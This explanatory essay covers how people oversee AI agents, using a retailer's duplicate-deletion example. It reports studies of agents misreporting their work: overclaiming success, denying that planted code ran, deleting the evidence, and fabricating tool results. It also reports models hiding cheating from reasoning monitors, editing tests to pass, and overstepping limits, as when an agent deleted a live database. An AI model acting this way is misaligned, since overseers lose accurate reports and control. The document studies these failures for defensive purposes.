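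Many faulty claims come from agents that did real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported a new version as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the old version. In a separate set of 339 faulty claims, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector that picks out each claim in a report and compares it with the trace. It found 87% of the faulty claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same underlying model found 60% when it was just asked to find unfaithful claims. The team used its own annotations as the correct answers, and a few of the alarms reflect a stricter standard of proof. Because the detector depends on the trace, it could also miss a false claim if the harness had left the evidence out.

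Agents can also alter the evidence of what happened. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents with a planted file that takes the name of a software module, so that a program loads the planted code by mistake. The code ran in 62 trials. The full traces contained signs of awareness in 46 of these, but the agents mentioned a security problem in their final reports in only 13. Some agents denied in their reports that the code had run, and some deleted or overwrote the file that proved it had. The researchers could tell what had happened because they kept an independent history of the file system.

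A report can also be accurate but incomplete. In one case from *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), a report described a test correctly but did not identify the two scripts behind it, so a model given only the report could not answer a question about them. Not every omission matters, since a report that repeated the whole trace would defeat its purpose.

The closing message in the retailer example would pass a simple comparison with the log, because it reports 600 removals and the log contains 600 deletions. Its claim that the deleted records were duplicates is more doubtful. A careful checker might notice that the trace shows only matching e-mail addresses and flag the assumption that each match was the same customer, but a checker that accepted the agent's definition of a duplicate would find nothing wrong.

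### Linking each claim to its evidence

Links in an agent's report let a reader go straight from a statement to the tool result or screenshot behind it. This saves time, but whoever creates the links decides which evidence the reader sees first.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of organising evidence for AI monitors. The software groups the pieces of a trace into activities, each with the request, the action and the response, and links every piece to its source. The monitor then has to find decisions that a user should verify. In one part of the test, the monitor saw 100 real coding sessions, each cut off before the user objected to something the agent had done.

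Organised evidence helped in most comparisons across eight models, but the best monitors still cited at least one correct piece of evidence in only 61% of the real sessions. Longer sessions were harder. With unorganised traces, the average for three of the models fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third.

People have similar trouble. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

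In the first study, participants used the ordinary interface and found it wordy and tiring to review. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. *Flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. *Citation* gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. *Specification* listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each completed requirement. Participants judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each design, and could always open the full trace.

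| Design | Wrong answers identified | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each design had its own tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. Eight of the 12 participants had also been in the first study. The participants' explanations may be more informative than the percentages. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and Flowchart, which shows the process most prominently, did worst. But with Specification, some participants felt lost without the process, and they went back to the full trace more often.

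For the third study, the team put the requirements and assumptions next to the full trace and linked each one to highlighted text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged answers, half of which were wrong, with this interface and with a copy of the ordinary one. The team balanced the tasks between the two interfaces.

When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old, a difference the researchers do not consider meaningful. The study had so few participants that the true effect could be anything from a moderate loss of accuracy to a large gain. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, compared with 3.6 with the old.

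The ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers prepared the summaries by hand and followed the agent's account, so the interface ticked any requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as complete. Participants could also search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have narrowed the gap in accuracy. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday use.

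Of all these designs, a list of assumptions would give the retailer's employee the plainest warning, if it included the line "Accounts with the same e-mail address belong to the same customer." Someone who knows that couples and small firms share addresses would probably object at once. But an agent that never treated its rule as an assumption might leave it off the list. A flowchart alone would show the employee only the steps of inspecting, matching, grouping and deleting, which look like a sensible way to remove duplicates.

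### Keeping the reasoning readable

An agent's written reasoning can show why it chose its rule. If the retailer's agent wrote at step 6 that each customer has a unique e-mail address, a reader or monitor could catch the error 25 steps before the first deletion. But written reasoning can omit or misstate what led to a choice, so the rule could still be wrong even if the reasoning showed no problem.

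*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published by Korbak and colleagues in July 2025, argues for preserving this source of evidence. Its authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity. They give two reasons to expect a model's reasoning to be informative: models tend to think out loud even when they do not need to, and hard tasks can force them to.

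The second reason is the design of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. As a transformer produces each token, information passes through its layers in one direction. A long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last needs more layers than the model has. To continue, the model must write down an intermediate result and read it back in at the first layer. The text therefore serves as working memory, and people can usually understand it because models learn from human language. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text.

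How developers train a model affects what it writes. The simplest method rewards only the final answer, so making the reasoning look good earns no reward. Models trained this way have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before cheating on a task.

Suppose a developer penalises every run in which a monitor finds the model writing about cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. Training rewards both changes equally because the penalty depends on the text. In Google's small training run for Gemini 4 Argon, the model made the second change, showing more signs of cheating and mentioning it less.

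The pressure can also be indirect. The same model weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that please a reader may also change its reasoning. A developer who uses a monitor only to find and repair flaws in the training tasks may still, over many training runs, favour models whose cheating the monitor misses.

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version. They don't think developers should always protect readable reasoning, because some training on the reasoning itself might make models much safer. They also make no recommendation on whether users should see the reasoning. Users such as the retailer's employee could report problems, but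 companies might then train the text to look harmless, which could make it less informative for everyone.

Developers have since followed part of this advice. OpenAI has studied how each stage of development affects monitorability and includes test results in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. Google published its Gemini measurements. The audit of three developers found that these disclosures are incomplete, and publishing them does not commit either company to keeping reasoning readable. There is less evidence that the results affect release decisions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its tests showed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessors.

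## Why the same agent behaves differently from one run or setting to the next

Suppose the retailer's employee has a good log and plenty of time, checks a whole run of the duplicate-accounts job and finds nothing wrong. That is only weak evidence about the next run, in which the agent may choose a different rule. An agent's behaviour can vary in several ways:

- *Between identical runs.* With the same instruction, data and tools, the agent matches accounts by e-mail address on Monday and by name on Tuesday.
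- *Between wordings or contexts.* "Remove duplicate accounts" leads to one rule and "tidy up repeated customers" to another.
- *Between sets of tools.* The agent matches accounts by customer number if it can look the number up, and by something else if it can't.
- *Between tests and real use.* The agent does well on a small, clean copy of the database and badly on the live one.
- *After an update.* The model's developer replaces it with a new version, or someone renames a database field, and a job that used to work goes wrong.

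Repeating a test under fixed conditions measures only how much an agent's behavior varies from run to run. Testers have to add new wording or a broken tool to the test to measure its effect.

### How a small difference spreads

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and picking one. Developers usually allow some randomness in this choice, which they control with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so identical runs should produce the same output.

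Setting a model's temperature to zero often doesn't make an agent's runs identical. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it and still found that results differed between runs. They point to the way servers do arithmetic. A computer rounds numbers as it adds them, so a total depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the number of other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can determine which one the model picks.

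A different token might change a phrase in a chatbot's reply, but in an agent's run it might be the name of a database column that every later step builds on. Tools can also make runs diverge. Suppose the retailer keeps customer numbers in a separate system and gives the agent a tool to look them up. In one run the lookup works, and at step 6 the agent decides to match accounts by customer number. In another the lookup is unavailable, so the agent matches by name, groups and keeps different accounts, and from step 31 deletes the accounts of strangers who share a name. Both runs inspect, match, group and delete, and both can end by reporting that the duplicates are gone.

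Even rare differences add up over a long run. If each of 40 steps had an independent 99% chance of going the same way in two runs, the runs would match from start to finish only 67% of the time. Real agents sometimes notice a wrong turn and correct it, so the calculation is only a rough guide. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *The Hot Mess of AI* that variance typically builds up over a run unless something actively corrects it, and that correction is often impossible once an agent has acted on the world.

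Rabanser and colleagues compared the sequences of actions that agents took on repeated attempts at a task. The agents chose similar kinds of action each time but varied the order. Even if earlier traces show an agent rechecking its groups before deleting anything, someone who has read them can't count on that order next time.

### The chance of succeeding every time

If the retailer runs the job every week, it needs to know how likely the agent is to get it right every week. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure for this called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks in a test. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can generate ten solutions, test them and keep one that works. It doesn't suit the retailer, which can't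 choose the best run after every run has already deleted accounts.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its pass^k on that task is pᵏ. Testers don't know p, so they run the task n times, count the c successes and estimate

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, for instance, 28 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 62%.

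Agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸) / 2, or about 58%. If an agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%.

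Any of these agents could score 90% on a test, but they need very different amounts of watching. An agent that fails the same task every time is easy to manage, because the retailer can stop giving it that task. If half the tasks are safe, an overseer can concentrate on the other half. If every task has the same one-in-ten chance of going wrong, past results don't help the overseer decide which run to check.

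### Scores from repeated runs

τ-bench puts agents to work in customer service for a simulated shop and a simulated airline. A second language model plays the customer, the agent has to follow a written policy, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the one correct state. In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of its attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

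If every retail task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight trials, would have been about 2%. The measured score was higher, so the model must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and done poorly on others. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to zero and let the simulated customer's wording vary, so the score reflects variation in the conversation as well as in the agent.

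GPT-4o is now an old model. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with release dates from early 2024 to mid-2026. They used τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill, they split reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics between them:

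- *Consistency*: whether repeated runs produce the same outcome, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
- *Robustness*: whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instruction.
- *Predictability*: whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- *Safety*: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results.

The team ran each task five times. It then tried five rewordings of each instruction, injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as field names and date formats.

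Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little, and less than accuracy did. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Most models handled faulty tools and altered formats well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Larger models generally broke fewer rules than smaller ones but were often no more consistent. The researchers suggest that this is because a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so its behavior has more room to vary.

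Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their reported confidence is closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, however, they did not get noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help an overseer choose which runs to check.

Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a public table that accompanies the research, shows how much an agent's consistency can differ from its accuracy. One agent succeeded in 80.8% of its runs and had an outcome consistency of 0.65. Another succeeded in 78.5% and scored 0.50. The best agent in the table succeeded in 83.1% and scored 0.77. The consistency score appears to be the share of the 26 tasks on which an agent got the same result in every run, because every score corresponds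 to a whole number of tasks (0.65 is 17 tasks and 0.50 is 13). If so, the first agent got at most 65% of the tasks right in every run, and the second at most 50%.

A high consistency score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent performs well, because an agent that always fails is also consistent. One agent in the table succeeded in only 32.1% of its runs and scored 0.69 for consistency. The test is also small. It uses only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier reviewers had found errors in the other 24, so a change on one task moves the score by about four points. Rabanser and colleagues used a single harness for each benchmark and say that other harnesses could give quite different results.

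Newer models also show a gap between single and repeated success, even on much simpler tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably.

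These are single questions with no tools, chosen so that the results reflect the model and not the software around it. The results don't measure how often an agent would fail over 40 steps. Kelly and colleagues also kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on a random sample of easy questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and these matter less for an agent that reads database records than for one that works from screenshots.

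### Why long runs fail in less predictable ways

An agent that fails in the same way every time gives an overseer something to look for. Hägele and colleagues studied how much of a model's error is of that kind. They split the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the part of an agent's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. If the retailer's agent wrongly matches by e-mail address in every run, its error is all bias. If it uses e-mail addresses in one run, names in the next and postcodes in a third, much of its error is variance. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, where every mistake is consistent, to 1, where no mistake is.

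The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. They generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

Hard questions take longer, so difficulty might explain the result. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question at their median length. The longer attempts were markedly less consistent but about as accurate. That largely rules out difficulty, but it doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency. An agent that makes an odd choice early on may need more steps to finish.

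Larger models did not reliably make more consistent errors. Within the Qwen3 family, they did so on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors tended to become less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even as a model improves. If bias² falls from 20 to 5 and variance from 10 to 5, total error drops from 30 to 10 while incoherence rises from 33% to 50%.

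Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like an industrial accident, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal steadily. The models they tested date from 2025, and they caution that a badly specified training objective could still produce consistent errors. An overseer can block a known, repeated mistake, such as matching by e-mail address, with one rule, but needs to check each run to catch mistakes that change from run to run.

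Averaging the answers from several attempts reduces variance, and in one experiment it fell in proportion to the number of attempts. This works for a question with a single answer, but it is usually impractical for an agent that takes actions as it works, because nobody can return the world to its starting state between attempts.

### When the right tool is missing

An agent that can't find the tool for a job may ask for it, improvise or pretend. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and Andre, 2026), a test of in-car voice assistants, gives agents 58 connected tools for jobs such as navigation and charging. According to *TRACE* (2026), which uses the same test, some tasks remove a tool, a parameter or a result that the agent needs. The correct response is to admit that the request is impossible.

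Even leading reasoning models frequently broke the car's policies or made up information to satisfy the user. In other tasks, the agent had to clear up an ambiguous request by finding the missing information itself or by asking the user. Even leading models passed fewer than half of these tasks consistently, mainly because they acted too early. The retailer's agent makes much the same mistake at step 6 when it picks a definition of "duplicate" without asking for one.

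Researchers call one group of these errors *tool hallucination*, a term Mitchell and colleagues use for inventing tools, calling real tools with the wrong parameters and misreporting what a tool returned. Calling an invented tool often does little harm by itself, since the harness has nothing to run and can return an error. A misreported result is worse because the agent carries on as if it had the data.

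Choosing a substitute is harder to judge than fabrication. When the customer-number lookup is unavailable, matching by name would be a sensible workaround for some jobs. It becomes an oversight problem if the agent says only that it removed duplicates, because the employee will assume it used the customer number as usual.

### When a tool fails without saying so

Whether an agent reports that a tool has failed depends heavily on how the tool fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked a model for facts that it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made the tool return nothing usable. In some cases the tool returned an error, and in others it returned an "ok" status with a blank, corrupted, outdated or redacted value.

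A response counted as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's result could not support, or if it declined for a false reason, such as claiming to have no access to account balances. With a typical business prompt, the model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, never responded dishonestly when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported "ok" but the value was redacted, 45.3% of responses were dishonest. Across all types of failure, the rate was 14.1%.

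The instructions may be part of the explanation. Sethi and colleagues examined nine widely used agent frameworks, and none of their prompts told the model what to do when a tool failed. When the researchers added a sentence requiring the model to declare whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. The model could evidently recognise most of the failures but didn't report them unless the prompt gave it a way to.

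Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older model, and each test item was a single lookup. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied longer tasks with working files, databases and a local web server. They broke a chosen tool call in one of nine ways and compared the agent's final answer with the truth. Every task had another route to the right answer. The four agents ran on Llama 3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and together they completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Some of the results were:

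| What the agent met | Correct answer | Fabricated answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| A timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| A demand to log in | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission refused | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Partial data was the most dangerous fault. In one run, an agent read a file that the fault had cut in half and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the true figure was $48,750. Among runs that didn't reach the right answer, 63% ended in fabrication when the data was partial, compared with 16% when the system refused permission. The 63% may be too low, because the partial-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired.

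In the mechanism Kaynar and colleagues call *silent ingestion*, the agent accepts bad data the first time it sees it and bases its answer on that data. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried it once or not at all. When the data was partial or garbled, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

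The paper concludes that the type of fault affects fabrication more than the model does. In its data, the type of fault explains only about 6% of the variation and the model about 4%, so most of the variation comes from elsewhere. The choice of model still makes a large practical difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated in 19.0% of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5%. A retailer that compared only their accuracy would miss this difference, because Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the right answer nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% against 67.6%).

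These results look much worse than the robustness scores from Rabanser and colleagues, who found that models mostly coped with faults. Differences between the two tests could explain the gap. Kaynar and colleagues used smaller models and aimed each fault at a call the task depended on, and six of their nine faults persisted however often the agent retried.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Fabrication rose by 8.3 percentage points when Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning. But Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Yin and others in which improving models' reasoning made tool hallucination worse. Both findings may hold, because letting a given model think before it acts is different from training a model to reason better.

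Partial results also occur outside the laboratory. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) examined 15 tools from the ToolUniverse collection. Many of the confirmed failures arose because a tool offered only part of the underlying data, and missing data or fields were the most common type of issue. The cases are meant as illustrations, not as a measure of how often such failures happen.

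Sometimes an agent can't fix the problem even if it notices it. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested services in commercial use, some of which return an empty list when a search term isn't on their approved list. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. The agents tried another term in only 11 of these, and none of the 11 found any data. They tried synonyms such as "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but they had no information about which term the service would accept.

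Most of the answers in those 94 runs expressed some doubt, but 28% stated without qualification that nothing existed, and 12% gave an invented figure. One model answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, a number it must have remembered or guessed.

If the retailer's customer-number tool fails by returning an error, the agent has a clear reason to tell the employee. If it instead returns an empty list marked "ok", the agent may conclude that these customers have no numbers and match them by name, leaving no sign of a problem in the trace.

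### From tests to real use, and after an update

Agents that do well in tests can still fail badly in use. Rabanser and colleagues list three failures by agents that had looked capable in internal assessments: Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, also warn that agents may behave differently in deployment than in evaluations. Individual incidents don't show how large the gap usually is, but τ-bench shows two ways it can arise.

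A test may not check everything that matters. τ-bench checks the final state of the database and the information the customer received, so an agent can pass even if it breaks the shop's policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

An agent may also succeed in one setting for reasons that don't carry over to another. When Yao and colleagues removed the written policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate on retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because it could mostly rely on common sense. On airline tasks, where the rules on baggage and refunds are less intuitive, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. A retailer with unusual rules for merging accounts would therefore learn little from an agent's success in a shop with ordinary ones. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully, in which case its scores would overstate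 how well it behaves in normal use.

Test results also go out of date as databases move to new systems, tools change their formats and developers release new models. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests over time. Most of the models they tested handled renamed fields and reordered data well, which is reassuring about small updates, but they say these are only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

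A new tool may be a bigger change than a renamed field. The experiments above remove or break tools, but none adds one. Suppose the retailer installs a tool that automatically merges accounts by its own rule. The agent may start using it without being told to, and what the employee has learned about how the agent matches accounts would no longer apply.

A new model can improve in one respect and get worse in another. The retailer's next model might make fewer wrong deletions but more often fail to mention that an obstacle, such as a missing file, had stopped it from doing part of the job. Someone who reads only the closing message could then assume that everything had worked.

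## Designs that test and limit variable behaviour

Suppose a retailer knows its agent may match accounts by e-mail address one week and by name the next. The retailer can test the agent before release to learn how often it makes mistakes, and restrict what it can do so that a mistake does less damage. The retailer needs both because testing doesn't show how the agent behaves in conditions nobody tried, and the restrictions block only the harms somebody anticipated.

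### Repeating the job and changing its conditions

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that running a test once and checking the output, as programmers often do, works badly for agents because the same test can pass today and fail tomorrow with no change to the code. It cites an earlier study in which agents followed 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs and inconsistency predicted failure.

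The retailer could make a copy of its database in which it already knows the true duplicates, restore the copy after every run, and test the agent under several conditions:

- *Repeated*: the instruction, data and tools stay the same for 30 runs or more. The retailer records how often every run succeeds (pass^k) as well as the average.
- *Reworded*: the instruction changes but its meaning doesn't.
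- *Missing tool*: the agent has no customer-number lookup.
- *Failing tool*: the lookup returns an error, half the records, or an empty list marked "ok".
- *Impossible*: the data can't support a correct answer, and the agent should report this.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating such variations automatically instead of keeping a fixed set of tests. Generating them automatically also makes it harder for an agent to find the answers online.

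Small changes to a task can make an agent that looks nearly perfect fail much more often. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) found that agents' success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the tasks were altered, so their failure rate almost quadrupled. Simple agents were also more robust under stress than agents with a more complex design. The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old, so the size of the drop may be different for current models.

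Tests of how an agent handles failing tools should include calls that work but appear to fail. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies cases where an action takes effect but the agent receives an error or a timeout. An agent that tries again may pay a refund twice. The paper's remedy is software that checks, before any retry, whether the action has already succeeded. This improved reliability without changing the model.

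### Tasks that nobody could complete

Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving agents "canaries", which include tasks with no solution, such as summarising a file that the tester has deleted. The agent passes if it reports that it can't do the task and fails if it produces a summary.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) applies this idea to programming by altering the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value, while in the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different values for the same input. No program that follows the specification can pass, so the right response, as *EPISTEME* (2026) explains, is to report the faulty test. An agent that passes has cheated, for instance by editing the tests.

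GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated on 54.0% of the conflicting tasks drawn from SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates do not cover later models.

The test itself can also be faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the benchmark's alterations had broken the test files, some of which would no longer compile. *CheatBench* (2026) avoids obvious contradictions because an agent may decide that the assignment is broken and try to repair it. Correcting a wrong test arguably helps if the agent tells the user, but otherwise the user will believe that the original test passed.

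A pass rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so the tester has to read the agent's report too. An agent that fails the test isn't necessarily honest, because it may have given up without saying why. *Truthgate* (2026) therefore checks agents against a record that the host computer keeps out of their reach. The record includes the tests the host re-ran and the files that changed.

The retailer could build its own impossible task from two accounts that share a name and contain no other information. The agent should answer that it can't tell whether they belong to the same person.

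### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the agent completes 300 test runs without a failure. If it fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations with no complications. The rule is a good approximation for more than 30 trials.

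After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is about 1%. A single failure in those 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. If a software company sells the agent to 200 retailers and each runs it weekly, that makes roughly 10,000 runs a year, and a 1% failure rate would mean about 100 failures. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't rule out 1%. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

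Testers can use the rule to decide how many runs they need. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, plans a few hundred runs per condition so that it can claim a damage rate below 1%.

Clean results also become less informative as failures become rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 520 clean trials should multiply the odds that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14, but the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3. A few hundred tests can therefore give a retailer good evidence against frequent mistakes but almost none against rare disasters.

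### When real use differs from the test

The bound applies only to runs like those in the test. Suppose the agent merges the wrong accounts in 30% of databases that contain small firms with a shared office e-mail address, and never makes this mistake elsewhere. If 1% of the test databases contain such firms, the failure rate in the test is 0.3%, and 300 runs have a 41% chance of showing no failures, which would put the upper bound at 1%. But if 20% of real databases contain such firms, the agent will fail in 6% of real uses.

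Repeated runs may also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. For example, 300 runs could be 30 on each of ten databases. If the agent always handles a given database well or always handles it badly, the retailer has only ten independent observations of how it handles databases in general. Ten clean results give an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate.

Repeating the same test fixes neither problem. According to Kaur, a test must be large enough, resemble real use, and measure something more general than success on its particular questions. If a model recognises a test and behaves differently during it, the results are not reliable evidence of how it will behave in real use.

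Published safety results often lack the details a reader needs to apply the rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI developers' claims of zero or near-zero failures. It notes that a result of "0%" may not mean no failures if the number of trials and the rounding rule are missing. Developers also count different things. One result counted repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each.

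### Limits that hold whatever the agent decides

The retailer could tell the agent never to delete an account unless the customer numbers match, but the agent might obey in most runs and not in others. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a prompt is only a request, so the software around the model has to enforce the rules.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend describing an agent's work in as much detail as a junior operator would need, while trusting it with no more access than an unknown piece of software. For the retailer this could mean several limits:

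- *Narrow permissions.* The agent can read customer records but can't delete them. It can only call a merge tool, which takes two account numbers and archives one of the accounts.
- *A fixed workflow.* Ordinary code makes a backup, looks up the customer numbers and groups the accounts, always in that order. The agent handles only the unclear cases, such as two spellings of one name.
- *Rules outside the model.* The merge tool refuses any pair with different customer numbers and stops after 50 merges until an employee has looked at them.

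These limits are easier to enforce when the tools are specific. Zhu and Cai explain that a structured call specifies an operation and its arguments, so the service that receives it can check both and record the request. The merge tool, for example, can compare two customer numbers. It would be much harder to check an agent that uses the retailer's website through a mouse and keyboard.

A tool can also be available for only part of a run. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools an agent can see as authority it holds, and proposes revealing high-risk tools only when the task needs them and someone has authorised their use. The merge tool could stay hidden until the accounts are in groups, which would prevent a merge at step 3.

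Researchers have also tried to make agents choose less powerful tools themselves. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests instructions to prefer the tool with the fewest permissions and to retry at the same level before moving to a stronger one. It also proposes training agents to use more powerful tools only as a last resort. That could help when the customer-number lookup fails and the agent has access to an administrator's login. But the model still makes the choice and could use the login in some runs, which withholding the login would prevent.

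Fixed workflows reduce variability more directly, because ordinary code groups the accounts the same way each time. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) argues that many agents fail at tasks they are able to do because they stray from the tools that successful runs have in common. It uses results from 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times. A better model may not solve this problem, but constraints during the run, such as a fixed workflow, could. However, a fixed workflow can't adapt. If half the customers turn out to have no customer number, the retailer's code won't produce a sensible alternative.

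### Stopping when the lookup fails

In the run where the customer-number lookup was unavailable, the agent matched accounts by name and deleted accounts belonging to different people with the same name. A required stop would have prevented this. For example, a rule could forbid the agent from merging or deleting anything if the lookup fails, and end the run with a message to the employee.

The rule must cover more than error messages, because the lookup can also fail by returning an empty list marked "ok". The harness could begin each run by looking up a test customer with a known number, and end the run if that number doesn't come back. The lookup could still fail later, so the merge tool should also fetch both customer numbers itself and make no changes unless it gets them. The agent could still choose to match customers by name, but the tool would not archive anything.

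An instruction alone can be quite effective. When Sethi and colleagues told a model to declare whether retrieval had worked, only a few responses were still dishonest. But a merge tool that checks the numbers doesn't depend on the agent's honesty.

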